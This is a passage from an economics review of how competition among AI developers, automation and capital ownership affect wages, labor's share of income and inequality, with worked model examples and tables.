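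AI could also narrow pay gaps within an occupation. The review describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which an AI assistant at one large company's customer-support centers raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 36% for the least skilled fifth of workers. Less skilled workers' pay will catch up only if employers reward the extra output. The company could instead serve the same number of customers with fewer people.

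Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's overall effects on the labor market appear "small and somewhat mixed." They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels even associate AI with a shift toward younger and less educated workers, though their results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI spread. Given this sensitivity to method, the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations is the most credible warning sign, but it is far from proof of a general loss of work.

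### What AI has added to output

Spending on data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual boom with a scenario in which spending on data centers and their equipment stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for producers in the United States.

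Rising share prices roughly double the effect, to 0.6% of GDP, because shareholders feel richer and spend more. Together, the two have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. With GDP at roughly $34 trillion, the combined gain is about $200 billion a year, which is modest compared with the wealth that AI has created for shareholders.

The boom has left some people worse off. Furman notes that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year. Carollo and colleagues add that prices for memory chips and software have risen enough to raise overall inflation, which costs households money whether or not they own shares.

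Furman's figures leave out any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses and can understate effects. American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* observes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. AI may be contributing to it now.

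### Can the evidence isolate the number of AI suppliers?

The studies of young workers, Danish employees and new businesses compare people or periods with different exposure to AI, so they can separate its effects from at least some other causes. The missing-jobs estimate does not isolate AI's effect. Furman's simulation isolates the effect of the spending boom, but only within a model.

Separating the effect of competition from the effect of AI itself is harder. Exposed and unexposed workers live in the same economy with the same AI suppliers, so comparing them shows the effect of AI as it is sold today, but not how that effect depends on the number of sellers. Comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't isolate competition either, because models also became far more capable as rivals caught up with GPT-4. If employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to trend, these studies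 couldn't show whether it would have fallen by 10% or 20% with a single supplier.

A better test would need a change in competition that had little to do with demand for AI. For example, a government might block one developer but not the others, or a cheap rival such as DeepSeek's R1 might become available to some companies earlier than to similar ones. Researchers could then compare prices, wages and profits between the two groups. Without such a test, claims about how extra suppliers affect wages rest mainly on formal models.

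## How do wages differ under one AI supplier and under many?

In Jackson and Kanik's 2026 theoretical model, competition between AI suppliers raises total output and removes monopoly profit, but lowers the pay of workers whom AI can replace. In a simple version, going from one supplier to many raises output by 5%, cuts replaceable workers' wages by 28% and raises AI builders' wages by 39%. Whether overall inequality rises depends on who owns the monopoly, how productive AI has become and how one measures inequality.

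### Two sectors and three kinds of workers

The model economy has an AI sector and a final goods sector, which uses workers and AI to make everything people consume. Jackson and Kanik group workers by their role in production instead of by their education:

- Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service, translation or routine coding.
- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI, though other businesses employ them too.
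- Final-goods workers, such as nurses and teachers, may use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

The AI sector produces a quantity *X* of AI:

*X* = *A* × *S*₁^*a* × *C*₁^(1 − *a*)

Here *S*₁ and *C*₁ are the substitutable and complementary workers who build AI, and *A* is the AI sector's productivity. Substitutable workers can help build AI, for example by checking its output, and the exponent *a* measures how much their work matters in that sector.

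The final goods sector produces *Y*:

*Y* = *B* × (*S*₂ + *X*)^*s* × *C*₂^*c* × *F*^*f*

*S*₂, *C*₂ and *F* are the three kinds of workers in this sector, and *B* is its productivity. The exponents *s*, *c* and *f* add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output.

Most of the results depend on the sum *S*₂ + *X*, which means that one unit of AI does exactly the same work as one substitutable worker. The number of workers of each kind is fixed and everyone works, so people who lose a job to AI find another one at lower pay.

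### Why wages follow the price of AI

Suppose AI that does one person's work costs 0.30, while a substitutable worker earns 0.35. Employers will buy AI instead of hiring, and workers will have to accept less until their wage reaches 0.30. If the wage fell below 0.30, employers would go back to hiring people. As long as employers use both, substitutable workers' wage must equal the price of AI.

The price of AI in turn depends on what its builders earn. In the simplest case, only complementary workers build AI, and each of them makes *A* units. One unit then costs the complementary wage divided by *A*. With many competing suppliers, the price equals this cost, so

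*complementary wage ÷ substitutable wage = A*

If *A* is 4, complementary workers earn four times as much as substitutable workers, however many there are of each. Training more engineers would lower engineers' pay at first, but that would make AI cheaper to build, which would lower substitutable workers' wages too. More people would earn the higher wage, but the ratio between the two wages would stay the same. Jackson and Kanik show that this result doesn't depend on the exact production functions, though it does require AI to be a perfect substitute for the workers it replaces.

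A monopolist charges more than cost. If its markup is *m*, the wage ratio falls to *A* ÷ *m*. A high AI price therefore protects substitutable workers, just as a tariff protects workers who compete with imports. Final-goods workers get no such protection, but they don't need it because they receive a fixed share of output, so their wage rises whenever the economy grows.

### A worked example

Jackson and Kanik illustrate the monopoly case with a small economy in which only complementary workers build AI. It has one unit of each of the first two kinds of worker and none of the third, the exponents *s* and *c* are both 0.5, and *B* is 1. The numbers below come from solving the model with these values, not from the paper.

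If a share *x* of complementary workers builds AI, output is

*Y* = √[(1 + *Ax*) × (1 − *x*)]

Each of the two inputs earns half of this output. The substitutable wage is therefore 0.5*Y* ÷ (1 + *Ax*), and the complementary wage is 0.5*Y* ÷ (1 − *x*). Before AI, *x* is 0, output is 1 and both wages are 0.50.

Now suppose *A* is 4 and many suppliers compete. The wage ratio has to be 4, so (1 + 4*x*) ÷ (1 − *x*) = 4, which gives *x* = 0.375. The 0.375 units of complementary workers who move to AI make 1.5 units of it. Adding the one unit of substitutable workers gives 2.5 units of routine work, while 0.625 units of complementary workers remain in final goods. Output is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25. The substitutable wage is 0.5 × 1.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.25, and the complementary wage is 0.5 × 1.25 ÷ 0.625 = 1.00.

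A monopolist's profit is its sales minus the wages of the people who build its AI:

*profit = 4x × substitutable wage − x × complementary wage*

The monopolist's profit is zero when it builds nothing and when it builds the competitive level of 0.375. Profit peaks at about *x* = 0.178. The monopolist then sells less than half as much AI as competing firms would, at 1.92 times its cost, and the wage ratio is 4 ÷ 1.92, or about 2.1.

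| | Before AI | Many suppliers | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of AI | 0 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| Substitutable wage (and price of AI) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Complementary wage | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Monopoly profit | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

When many competitors replace the monopolist, its owners lose 0.12 and substitutable workers lose 0.10, while complementary workers gain 0.28. Output grows by the difference, 0.06. The model measures wages in final goods, so they already reflect any fall in prices, and substitutable workers are worse off under competition, at least before taxes. Jackson and Kanik show that, with the larger output, taxes and transfers could make both groups of workers better off than under monopoly.

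Complementary workers lose so much under monopoly partly because the monopolist hires fewer of them to keep their pay down. Real developers bid against each other for researchers, which raises researchers' pay.

### Which outcome is more unequal?

The wage gap leaves out the monopolist's profit of 0.12, so total inequality depends on who receives it. The table compares several possibilities, with *A* still at 4.

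| Suppliers and owners | Gini coefficient | Income share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, no profit | 0.30 | 1.6% |
| One supplier, everyone shares the profit equally | 0.16 | 1.3% |
| One supplier, complementary workers share the profit | 0.21 | 1.4% |
| One supplier, 1% of people (complementary workers) get all the profit | 0.26 | 11.2% |

Monopoly has a lower Gini coefficient than competition in every row, because the narrower wage gap affects everybody and the profit is only a tenth of income. But if few people own the supplier, the top 1% gets a much larger share of income under monopoly. If the owners are all complementary workers with equal stakes, the top 1% does better under monopoly whenever fewer than about a quarter of the population shares the profit.

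The two measures start to agree as AI improves, because the monopolist's profit grows faster than the economy. At a productivity of 10, that profit would be about a fifth of all income. If 1% of people received it, the Gini coefficient would be 0.43, compared with 0.41 under competition. With so few owners, the Gini coefficient would be lower under monopoly than under competition until productivity reached about 7, and higher after that, even if the monopolist's behavior didn't change.

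The example also starts from equal wages, which is unrealistic. If AI mainly replaced highly paid lawyers and programmers, cheap AI would at first bring their pay closer to everyone else's. If it mainly replaced low-paid workers, competition would widen the existing pay gap.

### Two, three or five suppliers

Jackson and Kanik compare only the two extremes, although the actual market has four or five frontier developers. Their example extends easily to a few suppliers under Cournot competition, and the figures in the middle rows come from that extension, not from the paper.

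| Suppliers | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Total profit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.24 |
| Many | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.25 |

Three suppliers produce about three-quarters of the output gain from full competition and more than half of the wage cut for substitutable workers. The owners together still keep almost three-quarters of the monopoly profit, because much higher AI sales partly offset the lower markup.

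A few rival suppliers can combine drawbacks of a single supplier and of full competition. If there are three suppliers and 1% of people own them all, the Gini coefficient is 0.30, the same as under full competition, but the top 1% receives about 8% of income instead of 1.6%.

Fiercer competition would change this. If suppliers sold identical AI and competed only on price, having just two would lead to the outcome in the bottom row of the table. Real developers probably fall somewhere between these cases.

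### How should a socially minded developer set its prices?

The suppliers discussed so far try to earn as much as they can. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to pursue social goals as well as profit, and a company with such goals might choose a different price. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what price such a company should charge. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

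They begin with Lerner's rule, the standard formula for a company that maximizes profit:

*(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε*

Cost here means the cost of one more unit, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If *ε* is 3, the best price is 1.5 times the cost. Lehr and Restrepo multiply the right-hand side by a number *M*, which reflects the company's goals.

*M* is 1 for a company that wants only profit. Caring about total welfare lowers *M* toward zero, because a price above cost turns away customers who value AI at more than it costs to supply. Caring about the poor raises *M* if AI competes with low-income workers and lowers it if AI competes with high-income workers. Wanting to avoid disruption always raises *M*, because the company then dislikes any fall in wages, even among the well paid.

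Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to 525 American occupations. For each one, they imagine a single company whose AI can do the job at half the cost of a worker. Workers leave the affected occupation at a rate of 4% a year. In the cases where the company has social goals, it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit to the economy or to raise displaced workers' wages by $2.

| What the company values | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
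|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Profit and total welfare | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Profit, welfare, fairness and stable wages: AI for low-paid jobs | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Profit, welfare, fairness and stable wages: AI for high-paid jobs | 1.15 | 1.20 |

The profit-seeking company raises its markup over time because some of the workers competing with its AI leave the occupation. A company that also cares about stable wages should at first charge about the full monopoly price for AI that replaces low-paid workers, then cut its markup as they find other work. It should charge much less from the start for AI that replaces highly paid workers.

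Concern for the poor changes these prices little. Cashiers have some of the lowest-paid jobs in the United States, but their household incomes vary widely and are on average at the 42nd percentile. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so a high AI price cannot protect their wages. Even when Lehr and Restrepo make the company's concern for the poor ten times stronger, the best markup on AI for the lowest-paid jobs rises by only about one percentage point. This weakens the case for tolerating a monopoly to protect the poor, but not the case for protecting particular groups of workers.

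An earlier draft, Lehr and Restrepo's *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), considers a planner who controls the supply of AI, has no other policies available and cares equally about welfare and stable wages. At launch, the planner would choose a markup of 1.07 for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1.01 for AI that replaces the highest-paid, and would later set the price equal to cost. By this standard, a monopoly price protects workers far more than the losses to everyone else justify.

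The draft also gives a formula for several identical companies under Cournot competition. It divides the profit motive in *M* by the number of companies, so two companies that care only about profit charge the same price as one that gives welfare half as much weight as profit.

With many suppliers, prices are already close to cost, and a socially minded company has little reason to cut them further. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that its main social concern should then be the workers it displaces. But their formula assumes all the companies share the same goals. If only one developer held back to protect workers, it would lose some customers to less cautious rivals, and the workers would lose much of the protection.

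The recommended prices also leave out the cost of research and training. At a markup of 1.2 instead of nearly seven, Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 would have brought in about $2.9 billion, roughly a third of what the company spent on compute. A developer could afford to charge such prices only if it sold much more, or if investors or a government paid for its research.

### What if workers can change roles?

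Jackson and Kanik hold the number of workers of each kind fixed, which makes competition look worse for substitutable workers. If a fifth of them retrained as complementary workers, output with many suppliers and *A* at 4 would rise from 1.25 to 1.40. The two wages would stay at 0.25 and 1.00, but fewer people would earn the lower one. If everyone could retrain at no cost, everyone would earn 1.00.

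Competition also increases what a substitutable worker gains by retraining, from 0.37 with one supplier to 0.75 with many. But a middle-aged translator may have no realistic way to become a machine learning engineer.

Workers who left the labor force would not raise the wages of those who stayed. If a fifth of substitutable workers stopped working, AI would replace them at the same price, and the remaining workers would still earn 0.25.

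Substitutable workers fare better if they can help build AI. In a version of the example where their work matters as much as complementary workers' in the AI sector (*a* = 0.5), employers begin to use AI when *A* reaches 2. With many suppliers, the substitutable wage falls from 0.50 to 0.29 by the time *A* is about 3.5. By then all substitutable workers have moved into building AI, and their wage starts to rise with output. It returns to 0.50 when *A* is about 10.4.

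A monopolist delays this turning point and the recovery in substitutable workers' wages. When *A* is 4.6, these workers already earn slightly more with many suppliers (0.33) than with one (0.32), so monopoly protects them only temporarily in this version.

The AI industry seems unlikely to employ every translator and customer-service worker, though. Jackson and Kanik also consider AI that helps to build more AI. If it replaces substitutable workers in the AI industry too, the turning point never comes and the wage gap keeps widening.

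### Chips and the pace of invention

The model contains no chips, data centers or other physical capital, so with many suppliers, workers receive all income by assumption and the labor share cannot fall. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that the owners of any scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure, energy or land, would receive part of the gains.

The omitted payments to compute suppliers could be larger than the monopoly profit. In the competitive example, customers spend 0.375 on AI. If 58% of that went to compute suppliers, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, they would receive about 0.22, compared with the monopolist's profit of 0.12. Some of this money would pay the suppliers' workers, but much of it would go to owners of capital, who may live abroad. Jackson and Kanik study an economy that builds its own AI, whereas *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*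 (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines one that imports it.

The comparison also assumes that AI is equally productive with one supplier and with many. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether a monopoly might develop AI faster. In the example, a monopolist's AI would need to be about 24% more productive than the AI competing firms would supply to match the output of a competitive market. That gain would take less than four months if productivity doubled every year.

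A small difference in the pace of invention could therefore outweigh the 5% of output lost to monopoly. Monopoly profits might fund more research, as Goldstein and Salib argue about temporary market power, but a developer without rivals might also feel less pressure to improve. If rivalry speeds up invention, output would rise further, and wages for work that AI can replace would fall sooner.

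## Does the number of firms matter once machines can do most work?

Competition between AI developers can remove rents, but it can't stop income from moving to capital if machines become good substitutes for people. In several recent models, capital's share of income rises toward 100% even though no firm has market power. Economists disagree about whether this will happen, mainly because they disagree about whether some essential work will always need people. The number of firms still affects prices and which owners receive the returns.

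### How capital can gain without market power

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. Capital and labor are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

With equal weights on capital (*K*) and labor (*L*), the standard production function with a constant elasticity is

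*Y* = (0.5 × *K*^*ρ* + 0.5 × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Under full competition, each unit of capital or labor earns what it adds to output. It follows that

*capital share ÷ labor share* = (*K* ÷ *L*)^*ρ*

Suppose labor stays at one unit while capital grows from 1 to 16. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the ratio falls from 1 to 1/16, so the capital share drops from 50% to about 6%. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and the ratio rises to 4, so the capital share rises to 80%.

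| | Output | Capital share | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (*K* = 1), any elasticity | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *K* = 16, elasticity 0.5 | 1.88 | 6% | 1.77 | 0.01 |
| *K* = 16, elasticity 1 | 4.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| *K* = 16, elasticity 2 | 6.25 | 80% | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| *K* = 16, perfect substitutes | 8.50 | 94% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every firm in the table sells at cost, so there are no rents for competition to remove. Workers can still gain, since with an elasticity of 2 the wage rises from 0.50 to 1.25, even though labor's share of output falls from half to a fifth. The wage stays at its starting level only when machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

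If firms have market power and charge 1.25 times their costs, a fifth of output goes to rents. Competition that removes the markup raises the wage by a quarter, however much capital there is, but its effect on inequality shrinks as capital grows. If 10% of people own 90% of the capital and the firms, competition cuts their share of income from 58% to 50% when capital is 1, but only from 77% to 74% when capital is 16 and the elasticity is 2.

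These markups are on finished products. A markup on AI alone can protect the workers it replaces, as in Jackson and Kanik's model.

### Were capital and labor complements in the past?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, other shocks or redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this argument was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

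The essay argues that capital used to need workers. When there are too few workers to use them, each extra hammer is worth less and each worker's labor is worth more. So as the rich accumulated capital, they lowered their own returns and raised wages. The essay compares them to the owners of a desert's oases. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

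The evidence that capital and labor have been complements is strong. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labor. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. Piketty's main evidence against this is that Britain and France had both less capital relative to output and a lower capital share in the mid-twentieth century. Heavy regulation of capital in those years or the way economists count housing could explain this.

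All of this evidence concerns machines that still needed people at some stage of production. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell pointed out that capital receives only about 50% of the income from American computers and electronics once the whole supply chain is counted. No industry has yet automated every step from mining to the finished product.

Trammell and Patel expect this to change with full automation, by which they mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not depend on them. Adding robots would then no longer lead to a shortage of people to work with them, so the old correction would stop working.

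### How unequal could incomes become?

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, provided everyone's wealth gained equally from automation. Trammell and Patel doubt the gains would be equal, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house is of little use for making robots or running AI. Company shares, whose ownership is far more concentrated, would gain more. They suggest that the income Gini coefficient could settle at perhaps 0.95.

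Even that assumes everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live entirely on capital income, and one reinvests 80% of it and the other 60%. After 50 years, the thriftier family is 1.6 times as rich as the other if the return is 5%, and about 12 times as rich if it is 30%. In the past, accumulation on this scale would have lowered returns and raised wages.

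Investment returns are unequal too. Between 1980 and 2010, larger American university endowments tended to earn higher returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI could narrow this gap by giving small savers good advice, but they would still be unable to invest in some fast-growing private firms.

New entrepreneurs also break up old concentrations of wealth today. If machines did the entrepreneurs' work, the machines' owners would collect the new fortunes as well. This spiral of wealth concentration does not require a monopoly, because it would also occur with a thousand competing AI companies if the same families owned them.

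### Would accumulation stop before labor's share reached zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital would have to grow without limit for the share to reach 100%, but people will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting.

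Rapid progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital has to earn 33% a year before depreciation, indefinitely. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

The worked example gives a similar figure. With an elasticity of 2, the return on capital is 0.25 + 0.25 ÷ √*K*, which falls toward 25% as capital (*K*) grows but never below it. If savers require a 33% return, they stop adding capital when it reaches about 9.8, and the capital share settles at 76%. If they require only 15%, they never stop, and labor's share shrinks toward zero.

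A fully automated economy might easily clear Albrecht's hurdle. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes an estimate that an economy able to copy itself could double in size about once a year if labor were free. The estimate, which is based on tables of what each industry buys from the others, would imply a return near 100% when owners reinvest everything. But owners may not earn a high return in money even if the number of machines grows quickly. If one robot became 100 within a year but the price of robots fell by 99%, its owner would be no richer.

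Albrecht is right about the endpoint, but income could still become more concentrated. At a capital share of 76%, the ten owners in the earlier example would receive about 71% of all income, up from 50% at the start.

Albrecht also objects to the tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. Savers who require a certain return after tax will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it. Workers then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that redistribution can still reduce inequality, which is the purpose of the tax. Both can be right, since the tax could lower wages but raise enough revenue to more than make up for the loss. This becomes easier as wages shrink as a share of income.

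### Will people keep paying for human work?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to want things from other people even when machines can do everything. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81% of American workers were in agriculture in 1810, compared with about 1% two centuries later. Food became cheap, and people found new work that nobody in 1810 could have described. He expects the same to happen again, with live company, art and even podcasts gaining value because they come from a human.

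On Patel's podcast, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment that partly supports this. People bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print were much lower, but bids for the AI-made print were unchanged. Buyers seemed to be paying for a connection with the artist, which is hard to mass-produce.

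Imas thinks this could apply to far more than art. Even if software did all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis, patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis. But economists have hardly any data on how much extra people would pay, or for which services.

Trammell replies that machines will also make new things to buy. An economist in medieval Mongolia who knew only horses, yogurt and tents might have predicted that automation would soon give people enough of all three, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

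Demand for human work depends on investors' choices as well as consumers'. Someone who would always rather invest in another data center than pay for another concert will save more than other people and eventually own more of the economy. For demand to last, the people with most of the money must therefore keep paying for human work, and some of them show little sign of wanting to stop accumulating.

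### What if a few essential tasks stay human?

A stronger reason to expect high wages is that production may depend on its slowest step, which economists call a weak link or bottleneck. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of 0.3. If machines take over tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP and do them with infinite productivity, output is multiplied by

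(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity between tasks. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, infinitely well. Output would rise by less than 20% if *σ* were low enough, because everything else would limit it, but would more than triple if *σ* were 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody can measure for future technology.

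Jones and Tonetti also offer an explanation of why past automation barely changed the capital share. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%. Machines took over more tasks, but they also made those tasks so cheap that spending on each one fell. The task figures are rough because they came from asking an OpenAI research tool which tasks were automated in each decade.

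In the long run, capital's share of income depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, the capital share reaches 100%. If people always have to do 3% of them, it falls to zero, because the machines' output becomes almost free. In an intermediate case, the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and the capital share stays near 36%. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the three cases diverges well before 2060.

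A high labor share would not guarantee equality. Wages would be high for most people if almost anyone could do the tasks still left to humans, but if those tasks required rare skills, the income would go to a small group of specialists instead of a small group of owners.

Researchers have proposed several candidates for these tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) focuses on physical work. Moving around and handling objects come easily to people but can take enormous computing power, so people might keep doing such jobs for a long time, which would keep the labor share above zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the scarce input will be people who can check AI's work. If companies deploy AI agents faster than people can verify the agents' work, some of the apparent output will be worthless or harmful.

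### What would a replaceable worker earn?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that bottlenecks protect workers only for a while. A bottleneck is work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or delivering food. Restrepo assumes full competition, algorithms that can eventually do any job, and compute that grows without limit. Under these assumptions, automating a bottleneck becomes more and more worthwhile because the bottleneck holds back everything else. People are left with work that the economy can grow without, perhaps hospitality or the arts.

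If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to do everything people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns the value of the compute that the worker saves. This wage is positive but stops growing, while labor's share, *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), falls toward zero as compute expands.

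Restrepo uses estimates for the brain to put human work at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second per person, or about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people. The paper on Moravec's paradox puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at roughly 10²². If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match the human total in about 6 to 11 years. If algorithms could do every job by then, labor's share would be 50%, and five more years of such growth would reduce it to less than 1%.

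Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that compute can keep growing like this, because chipmakers are approaching physical limits. They also argue that some tasks might need far more compute, citing a best AI score of 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Later models have scored far higher, which weakens that example.

Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. By contrast, Korinek and Suh (2024) find in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages collapse if machines can do every task, and may fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. If instead there is always a large supply of tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever.

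Much of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines that depend on their labor. In the worked example with 16 units of capital, the wage is 1.77 when the elasticity is 0.5. If new technology suddenly turned the same machines into perfect substitutes, the wage would fall to 0.50. That is no lower than when capital was 1, but people working at the time would lose more than 70% of their wage. Thompson and colleagues make the same objection and add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid what they contribute.

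### Would today's owners keep their property?

Thompson of Stratechery finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys its owners and the property law of 2025. Thompson expects that ideas about property would change if such abundance arrived, and asks whether owning robots would matter to people whose material wants were met.

Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but thinks several of them are unlikely to hold. People would have to stay in control, make sound investment decisions among far more capable machines, and keep most of the capital. If AI systems could own property, they might earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything, which would make inequality among humans a minor problem.

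Mowshowitz also isn't troubled by inequality itself, and would happily accept a thousand times today's wealth while someone else owned a galaxy. Mowshowitz thinks the better objection is that great wealth turns into political power. Trammell and Patel's forecast is therefore best read as a description of what private ownership would lead to if humans kept both control and today's property rules.

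### Who earns the returns if models are cheap?

If many developers sell equally good models, they earn little from them, and the returns go to the owners of whatever remains scarce. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the gain. Open-weight models that stay only months behind the frontier would make AI more like electricity. But the owners of the chips, power stations and land needed to run the models could still collect much of the gain if those remain scarce.

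Chips are scarce at the moment. Patel noted in June 2026 that renting an Nvidia H100 cost more than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and far more numerous, because smarter models had made each hour of computing more valuable. In earlier decades, by contrast, the number of transistors grew at least a trillion-fold, yet computing's share of the economy shrank because its price fell even faster. Chip owners will earn a growing share only if people keep finding valuable new uses for computing as quickly as companies add capacity.

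The extra profits that owners earn while chips, data centers and power plants are scarce should shrink as companies build more of them, and should shrink sooner if there are more suppliers. The owners would still receive the normal return on a very large stock of capital.

Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. Its owners' share of income depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Suppose land receives 5% of income and everything else used in production grows 16-fold. Land's share rises to 46% if the elasticity of substitution between land and the rest is 0.5, but falls to about 1% if the elasticity is 2.

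Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of a rise. Land suitable for solar panels is still cheap. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. They expect resource owners to receive most of the income only if solar panels and robot factories fill the available space, which may be a long way off. Forethought's summary also concludes that a shortage of raw materials is not a hard barrier to growth.

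Shortages could hurt workers much sooner in some places. Korinek and Suh find that inputs nobody can reproduce may worsen a fall in wages. Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI fails if its residents must bid against data centers for land and energy. Competition between developers would not help these workers, because every additional data center also needs land and power.

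## Who owns the competing firms?

Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 own equal parts of a company worth $100 million, so each has $10 million. If a court splits the company into five and gives each owner a tenth of every piece, each owner still has $10 million. Competition among the five companies may help customers and lower profits, making the ten owners less rich, but nobody else becomes an owner. If each of the five companies had its own group of ten owners, fifty people would have $2 million each. If all the residents had equal stakes, each would have $100,000, whether there was one company or five.

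Frontier developers have different founders and employees, but several share the same large investors. Most households own very little of any of them.

### Who owns shares in the United States?

According to Trammell, the richest 1% of Americans owned 54% of households' listed shares in 2023, while the poorest half owned 1%. The last column of the table shows what each group would gain from a $100 billion rise in share values, assuming about 133 million households and equal holdings within each group.

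| Wealth group | Share of listed stock | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $40,600 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $3,260 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $113 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $15 |

On the same assumption, the Gini coefficient for share ownership is 0.90, but the true figure is probably well above that because holdings within the top 1% are very uneven. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

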